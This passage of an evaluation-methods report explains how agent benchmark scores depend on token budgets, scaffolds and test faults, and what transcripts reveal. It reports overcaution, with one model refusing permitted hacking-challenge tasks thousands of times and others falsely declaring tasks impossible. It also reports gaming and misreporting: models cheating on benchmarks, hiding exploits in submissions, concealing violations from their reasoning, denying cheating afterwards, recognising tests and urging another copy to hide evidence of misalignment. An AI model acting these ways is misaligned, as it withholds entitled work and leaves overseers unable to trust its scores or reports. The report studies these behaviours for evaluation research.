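|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

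The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more problems.

The size of a gain also depends on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are much smaller because those comparisons start from budgets that were already large.

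The evidence that token budgets were too small was clearest on the institute's hacking challenges. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, which the paper defines as gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. About 8% of the challenges went unsolved with fewer than 10 million tokens. No model completed *The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million.

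AISI compared the number of tokens models need for a task with the time a person needs, using 78 hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it used the successful attempt by any model that took the fewest tokens. The token count rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

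For current frontier models, the 80% horizon on AISI's hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher budget also makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. AISI earlier estimated, over a longer period, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If that rate held for the past year at the lower budget, the horizon would have doubled about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

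McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models on six benchmarks to see what had improved. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, and on five they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. They needed significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four. Testing with a small token budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

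Researchers disagree about whether progress levels off as the budget grows. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models on *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower*, found no plateau: multiplying the budget by a given factor added a similar amount of progress each time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau for models from every release period. It also found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The two papers' findings on the plateau are compatible if the hacking tests used budgets too small to reach it.

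Giving an agent more tokens per attempt can lower the cost of each success at first, but eventually raises it. In a hypothetical case, 100 attempts, each with a $5 limit, produce one success in total, at a cost of $500. A $20 limit produces ten successes at about $200 each, while a $100 limit produces twelve at about $800 each, because most of the additional money goes to attempts that fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their own tests on difficult hacking challenges. The limit with the lowest cost per success indicates what an attacker on a tight budget would spend, but a well-funded attacker might spend far more to get the last two successes.

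### What the joint exercise changed

The third joint exercise of the International Network, which produced the earlier results on AI judges, also covered cybersecurity. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two openly released models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier capture-the-flag challenges. In the standard set-up, each model had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then varied one setting at a time.

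Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely improved results, even though Model E had used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. This may be because Model E often repeated itself. Its transcripts show that it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts, and made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 29%. Seah and colleagues concluded that the limit didn't cause these failures. Both models had got nearly all their successes within the first million tokens, whereas the newer models were still improving at 50 million.

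Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Model E's success rate fell once the temperature went above 0.85, while Model F's hardly changed. (The list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results and the statistical analysis both show the drop in Model E.) The testers had restricted Model F to its more probable tokens, which may have protected it at high temperatures, so the result may reflect this restriction more than a difference between the models.

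Removing either the shell tool or the Python tool made little difference to success rates. The agents ran shell commands from Python, or Python from the shell, but used many more tokens. In a hierarchical model of all the results, neither the tools nor the prompts had a significant effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting.

Faults in the test machines may have mattered more than the agent's settings. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that anyone could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

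These faults could account for the whole difference between the models. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its Intercode attempts and Model F in 56.5%. If every failure with signs of a fault had been a success, the rates would have been about 72% and 74%. This assumption is extreme because the agents could still have solved the tasks by other routes, and the search for faults included words such as "timeout", which an agent's own slow program can also trigger. Even so, Model E's 11-point lead is hard to interpret because the possible correction for Model F is 17 points.

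### Separate planning and self-correction

Scaffolds that make a model plan or check its work, as people do, sometimes lowered scores in Starace's tests. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, so they can be compared fairly. Gemini answered 86% of the Level 2 questions correctly when it planned and then acted, but 75% when it also had a rater. Haiku answered only 23% of the Level 1 questions correctly with the plan-then-act scaffold, clearly fewer than with either of the other scaffolds. The data also didn't support Starace's prediction that planning would help most on tasks with attached documents, although only 16 questions had such files.

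Prompts that ask for more deliberate reasoning didn't help in the joint exercise either. Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with a prompt that told it to reason step by step, though the drop may be due to chance. A plan can even hinder an agent. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, realised at the last of four planned steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

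The best-known evidence against self-correction is an older paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 to review their own answers without outside feedback. Scores generally fell because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues pointed out that earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, as Reflexion did on HotpotQA.

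Those models predate today's reasoning models, which check their work as they go. McFadyen and colleagues provide a partial update, because their agents could keep revising their answers. After each submission, agents in one condition learned whether the answer was correct, while agents in the other were told only that it had been saved. The table shows how many percentage points submissions after the first added to the score on each benchmark.

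| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect only on the first two. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools and so could not test their answers. On the software tasks, an agent can already get much of the same information by running its program and seeing it fail.

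Any correct submission counted, so the gains without feedback don't show that the models knew which of their answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct solutions once they had them. So the problem that Huang and colleagues described persists in some reasoning models, mainly on questions where nothing outside the model can confirm an answer.

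More reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Kapoor and colleagues ran several models at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher level reduced accuracy in most runs. None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding a separate critic to an agent whose model already reasons at length. In METR's comparison, which comes closest, the scaffold with raters seemed to suit GPT-5 but not Opus 4.5. A critic is most likely to help if it has information that the model lacked, such as the output of a test.

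### Two readings of a low score

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. These experiments suggest how to tell the two apart:

| What the testers find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Success is still rising at the largest budget | Weak elicitation: a bigger budget would give a higher score |
| Attempts run out of tokens, but a bigger budget doesn't help | Lack of ability, at least with this scaffold |
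| Another scaffold does much better on the same tasks | Weak elicitation with the first scaffold |
| The agent solves a task in some attempts and fails in others | The ability is there but unreliable |
| A file is missing or a prompt is wrong | Nothing about the model until someone fixes the fault |
| Success is flat across budgets and several good scaffolds, on tasks that people have solved | Lack of ability |

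Agents often get mixed results when they attempt the same task several times. On Intercode, this happened on 49% of the tasks for Model E and 57% for Model F, so a single attempt would have been misleading on about half the benchmark. Prompts can also hide an ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 withheld correct answers it had already found in a benchmark of web tasks because it was instructed not to guess.

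Testers often call their scores lower bounds on a model's ability, because a better scaffold or a bigger budget could only reveal more of it. This is right in principle, since a single success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may also fail at tasks it is able to do. The argument is strongest when scores are still rising with the budget, as they were for AISI's hacking tasks.

But a score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the successes are genuine. Leaked answers and other forms of cheating can push the score above the model's real ability. Luck can do the same, so after only a few attempts, the cautious lower bound is the bottom of the confidence interval, not the observed success rate. If testers try many scaffolds on the scored tasks and report the best result, part of that result is luck. Even a sound lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test.

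Lower bounds are also hard to compare. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper, and less on the others. If one model's score is close to the best it could achieve and another's is far below, the difference between the scores is weak evidence of which model is more able. A loose lower bound is a particular problem for safety decisions, because a developer may be reassured by a low score that mostly reflects a small budget.

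### When tuning overstates ordinary use

Extra effort can also make a score too optimistic. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open models whose developers had trained them further on records of agents resolving software issues. This takes the effort in the experiments above a step further by changing the model itself. The extra training had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 percentage points.

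The researchers then tested these models on other coding tasks, including writing, completing and repairing functions in Django, the software project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The models did worse than their untrained versions in 18 of 28 comparisons, although training that made them better programmers in general should have raised these scores too. The most striking case was OpenHands LM 32B, which gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 33 on repairing Django functions.

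The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and each task was attempted only once, so minor differences mean little. Two of the models also sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which explains some of the worst results. A gain that doesn't transfer can still reflect a real ability. Before the extra training, a model may have known how to fix the bugs but not how to operate the agent's tools, and the training would then have revealed an ability it already had. Even so, a user can't infer much from such a gain about how the model will do on a different kind of coding.

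Generous test conditions are more realistic for some uses than for others. Allowing hundreds of submissions with feedback is fairly realistic for an attacker, who can test each exploit. A patient who asks a model for medical advice usually acts on one answer and has no one to tell them whether it was the model's best.

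## What the transcripts show

A score records whether an attempt passed, which can be a misleading measure of what the agent is able to do. An agent may fail a task within its ability because it refused to start or a file was missing, or pass one beyond its ability because the testers left the answer in the sandbox. The transcript often reveals such errors, since it contains every command the agent gave and everything it got back.

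| Recorded result | What went wrong | What the transcript may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The model refused | Apologies in place of an attempt |
| Fail | A tool or file was broken | The same error after several reasonable commands |
| Fail | The task was impossible or unclear | Sound work that stops at a missing piece of information |
| Fail | The tests were faulty | A solution that seems to work |
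| Pass | The agent cheated | Commands aimed at the scorer or at systems outside the task |
| Pass | The answer had leaked | The answer in a tool's output, or in the model's text before it has done any work |
| Pass | A guess was enough | An answer with no work behind it |

### Refusals recorded as failures

AISI searched for such errors in 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at each of 71 private capture-the-flag challenges. Many of the transcripts were over 10,000 words long. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts by hand, then counted the messages and tool calls in all the transcripts. They also searched for telltale phrases and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages in a small subset.

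The most serious problem was that a model AISI calls B4 refused repeatedly within the same attempt. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this text with the tool for submitting flags, so the scaffold treated it as a wrong answer and let the attempt continue. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

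Other models gave up less obviously. After some initial work, three of them started calling the task impossible, asking for more information or writing instructions for a user who didn't exist. On ten unsolved challenges, such statements appeared in 20–60% of their messages. Another model, A1, wrote a letter beginning "My dearest friend" to say it had given up.

Suppose an agent refuses in 30 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 28. Its success rate is 28% over all attempts and 40% over the attempts it didn't refuse. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of its ability, because the challenges it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. AISI showed that B4's score was unreliable, but it didn't repeat the attempts with the refusals fixed, so we don't know what the score should have been.

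The analysis also shows why one check isn't enough. GPT-4.1 labeled almost none of the sampled messages from the newest model by B4's developer as refusals. A phrase search found an apology in 10% of that model's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. These results can both be correct, because the first is a share of messages and the second a share of transcripts, but a tester who had only the labels might have missed the problem.

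### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

An agent can also do the work properly and fail because the tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to have few such tests, since three engineers had reviewed each of its 500 problems in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

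They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the problem description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

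The 59.4% covers only problems OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Auditing failures is also little help in finding tests that are too lenient, since those produce passes.

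Some models passed problems that should have been almost impossible for them. OpenAI counted 31 such passes by GPT-5.2. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't specified in the problem description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, so it apparently remembered the release notes from its training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions.

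OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

### Passing by the wrong route

CAISI, the American center, used a language model to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, and people then checked each success that the search found. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which an agent finds information it shouldn't have, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scorer without doing the task. These were some of the successful cases:

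| Benchmark | What the agent did | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found a flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 of 498 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a general fix, for example by disabling the check that was failing | o4-mini: 5 of 498 tasks |
| CVE-Bench | Disabled a server by flooding it with random data instead of exploiting the intended flaw | GPT-4o; other models found other loopholes |

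Successful cheating on SWE-bench Verified would have changed a model's score by about one percentage point at most. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at flags on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. Failed attempts don't inflate a model's score, but they are evidence about its propensity to cheat.

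AISI later measured attempted cheating in its own hacking tests with an automated monitor. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried it at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted them to. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that wasn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates from AISI's charts:

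| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores.

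AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. By contrast, NIST reports that when researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tested models on "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, more capable models generally cheated more, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. Cheating is easy to detect on an impossible task because no model can pass it honestly, but such a task may also provoke cheating that would be rare on a solvable one. In AISI's most extreme case, a model tried to get into the institute's own systems during a task that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable.

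AISI and CAISI also use different definitions. AISI counts actions that are out of scope or against the rules. According to NIST, CAISI doesn't limit cheating to violations of explicit rules in the prompt, so a model that looks up a solution online may be cheating even if nobody told it not to. The two organisations' rates therefore can't be compared directly.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had a much larger effect when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

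METR normally counts cheating as failure, whether or not the attempt passed. It also calculated the 50% time horizon under two other rules:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What length of task does the model complete by permitted means, given that it sometimes cheats instead? |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do on the attempts in which it follows the rules? |
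| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | What length of task can it get the scorer to accept by any means? |

The three rules can give different success rates for the same set of attempts. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, and three attempts pass honestly, four fail honestly and three pass by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 60% if they count as successes. If the model had been unable to cheat, each of those three attempts would have either passed or failed, so its success rate would have been between 30% and 60%.

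A company that wants to give the model real work has good reason to use the 30% figure, because a cheated result may be useless to it. But using that figure to measure ability means assuming the model couldn't have honestly completed any task it cheated on. The 60% figure includes successes that relied on loopholes that may exist only in the test. The 43% figure, which excludes attempts where the model cheated, is a fair estimate of honest ability only if cheating is unrelated to the chance of honest success. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, this estimate will be too high, because many of the excluded attempts would probably have failed.

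METR didn't consider any of the three readings a robust measurement. The lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR caught, and METR believes the prompts and exact task wording can also change how often a model cheats. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest reading is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

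METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures, and the trend doesn't help identify a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions or tone.

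GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests, but GPT-5.4's rate was slightly higher in AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of AISI's 475 runs (95% Wilson interval: about 11% to 18%), so AISI's figures don't clearly separate the two models.

### How reliable are the readers?

Most of these findings depend on a language model to read the transcripts, because people can't read them all. Using a model is fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long, failed attempts for one kind of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100.

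Mohl and colleagues tested how well such scanners find four kinds of benchmark flaw. They developed their prompts on one set of transcripts, adding artificial flaws because real ones were rare, and then ran the prompts unchanged on new transcripts. Human reviewers graded a sample from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether the agent passes). The table treats grades of 2 and 3 as real flaws. The last column is calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

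| Flaw | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | about 39% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | about 38% |
| Guessing was enough | 93% | 44% | about 61% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 17% | about 17% |

Only a small share of the flags for broken tools were correct, mostly because the flaw was rare. GPT-5.4 correctly cleared 89% of the transcripts without it, but the 11% it wrongly flagged still far outnumbered the real cases. Commands often fail in ordinary work, and the scanner couldn't always distinguish the failures that the task's designers had intended. A person therefore has to check the flags before anyone acts on them.

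Missed flaws also increase the number of transcripts in which the scanner must find no flaws before a flaw rate of 5% looks unlikely. That number is about 240 if the scanner detects only a quarter of the flaws, twice as many as if it detects half.

The scanners still found real flaws in well-known benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research, one task was to run several scripts and report the labels on the resulting plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts. Other tasks rejected "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue", or accepted a guess that a p-value was "<0.05". The human grades aren't a perfect standard either, since the reviewers could see the scanners' output and might have missed flaws.

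Judging whether an agent behaved safely seems even harder. In the international exercise on fraud and information leaks, Seah and colleagues found that one judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge models were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both models were stricter in Mandarin.

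Some disagreements were about the task itself. For example, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Other disagreements were about the agent's actions. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

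A judge's lenient errors make an agent look safer than it is. If 46% of an agent's responses are safe and the judge passes another 25% that people would fail, the reported safety rate is 71%. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor was acceptable, so some of the discrepancy comes from unclear standards and would remain even with a better judge.

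### Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect

Evaluators now use specialised software to analyse transcripts. Docent lets them explore a collection of transcripts interactively with a language model's help. Kapoor and colleagues used it to find the data leak in their customer-service agent. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with AISI, runs scanners over many transcripts and stores the results. Mohl and colleagues used it to build their scanners.

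*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) extends Inspect Scout to very long runs. The analyst first describes the context of a family of tasks and writes a fixed list of activities to look for. The software then puts the run on a timeline, with one turn for each output of the agent. It extracts recorded events such as compactions and token use directly, while judge models label what the agent was doing. Each label links back to the part of the transcript it came from.

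Transect's developers demonstrated it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them from work the main agent delegated to sub-agents. According to Transect's labels, the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and producing the manuscript, with little sustained work on forming hypotheses, which might not have been clear from the finished paper alone.

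But such a finding depends on the labels. If an analyst defines hypothesis formation narrowly, an idea that comes up during debugging will count as operational work. Transect's built-in labels for sub-agents have a similar weakness because they are based on the instructions each sub-agent received, which may differ from what it did.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts can choose the judge model, the rubric, the unit of text to label and the statistics, and that each choice may seem reasonable. Someone who expects to find deception could unintentionally bias the result by adjusting the rubric until the software finds some. Transect records these choices so that others can repeat the analysis with different ones. It can also show whether several judges agree, but they may all make the same mistake. A stronger check is to settle the definitions on one set of transcripts and test them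 on another that people have graded, as Mohl and colleagues did.

### Models that recognise a test

Transcripts sometimes contain signs that a model has recognised it is being tested. In the English part of the fraud and leakage tests, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases for one model and five for the other. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number, complied and described the work as an exercise with a fictional character. Unrealistic tools probably prompted some of these remarks. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment.

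A model's remark that a task looks like a test doesn't show that it would have behaved differently outside the test. Showing that requires a comparison, such as running the same task with and without the signs that it was a test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

It is even harder to tell from a transcript whether a model failed on purpose, because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's findings, reports that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. This does not show how often they do so unprompted.

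The reasoning text might reveal such a plan, but AISI's results on cheating suggest that it often won't. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning text for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. AISI also found that, when asked afterwards, models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

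An incriminating passage in a transcript is easy to overinterpret. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes an AISI report that criticised many scheming tests because they "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. In a test for deliberate underperformance, the control might be the same task in a setting where the model has no reason to do badly. A large, repeatable gap in performance between the two settings would be better evidence than a suspicious sentence.

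METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. This was partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's reasoning text, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a later model misbehaved much less in its transcripts, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out whether it had.

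## Evidence from real work

Every score described so far comes from a task that a tester wrote or chose. To find out whether such scores predict what agents do in ordinary work, researchers have run controlled trials and asked people to review agents' work. AI companies have also published records of their own use, and one has let outsiders study the pace of its research.

### Developers with and without AI

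In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the tasks that suited it, and the comparison would partly have reflected differences between the tasks. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

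The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, according to the study's abstract, which is reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of about 39% and 38%, respectively. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards. They couldn't entirely rule out an effect of the experiment itself.

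The trial used models that are now long out of date, and it measured people with an AI helper, not agents working alone. But the developers' error still matters. They were wrong about the direction of the effect even after doing the work, and surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them can be wrong in the same way.

METR updated the trial in February. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models do seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks, a true saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of those five, the remaining seven hours of work take six hours with AI, and the measured saving is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger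 than the raw data showed.

Many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once. If three tasks would each take an hour alone, and a developer finishes all three in two hours, AI has saved an hour. But timing each task separately gives two hours instead of one, which looks like a slowdown. METR is considering other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

### What reviewers accept

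The tests in SWE-bench check how a program behaves, but a project's maintainers also have to read and maintain the code. METR compared the two standards in a March 2026 study and found that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into a project's main version.

Benchmark tests can pass code that maintainers would reject, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct code, so a score can be too high or too low. For someone who wants finished code, the maintainers' standard is the relevant one. If an agent passes the tests on 80 of 100 issues and the maintainers would reject 30 of those changes, the agent has produced usable code for 50% of the issues. A rejection doesn't prove that the agent lacked the ability, because maintainers also send back people's first drafts, and people get to revise them. A fair comparison would have reviewers judge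 human and AI changes for the same issues without knowing which is which.

Experts have also reviewed agents' attempts at AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a Princeton-based team that includes Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser, describes a method the team calls shadow evaluation. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave frontier agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for model calls and computing. The answers weren't online or in any training data, and the people who judged the agents' work had spent months on the same questions.

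The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these based on poor or synthetic data. The agents' own AI reviews raised many of the problems the experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model calls unspent, although the agents could see the remaining budget and the team had encouraged them to use it.

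Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The evidence of unspent budget and early retreats comes from the agents' logs, which the team spent over a hundred hours reading, so it doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

A company whose staff regularly use agents can measure how often the agents succeed at real work. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it used an AI classifier to review tasks that researchers had given to coding agents and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI measured each task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would need to do it. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

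In November OpenAI published a longer series, with a method that had changed somewhat since September. It estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. This table combines OpenAI's report with figures from a Russian news article about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

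| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train or test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models) | 25% |

Because of these differences, a change in what researchers delegate can look like progress. If half of an agent's tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, its average success rate is 52%. If monitoring rises to three quarters of the tasks, the average rises to about 66% with no improvement in the agent. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks. Such a change could also hide progress, since OpenAI's September report found researchers handing over more high-level and longer work.

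The time estimates are another weak point, because nobody timed a person on these tasks. In METR's speedrun study, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates of human effort were too low by a factor of about 1.6. If the estimates in OpenAI's data were off by the same factor, tasks labelled as two to four hours would take a person about three to six, and the agents would be better than the table suggests. Leaving out uncertain cases can also raise or lower the reported rate.

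Unaided success is also a strict standard for tools that people use interactively. OpenAI's September data, which covered January to July, included successes that needed help. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who corrects an agent once in an afternoon may still save most of the afternoon, but the November figures would not count that task as a success.

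The researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used a little over $600 of model calls a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount. These answers measure what people believe about the tools, and METR's trial showed that such beliefs can be far from the truth. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

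Google DeepMind released similar data with its Gemini Argon model, although for only one period. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, agents at Google reach 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

A company can complete more tasks without improving its models any sooner, for example if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at the models themselves. Over 11 weeks from August to October, METR's researchers studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training, staffing and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

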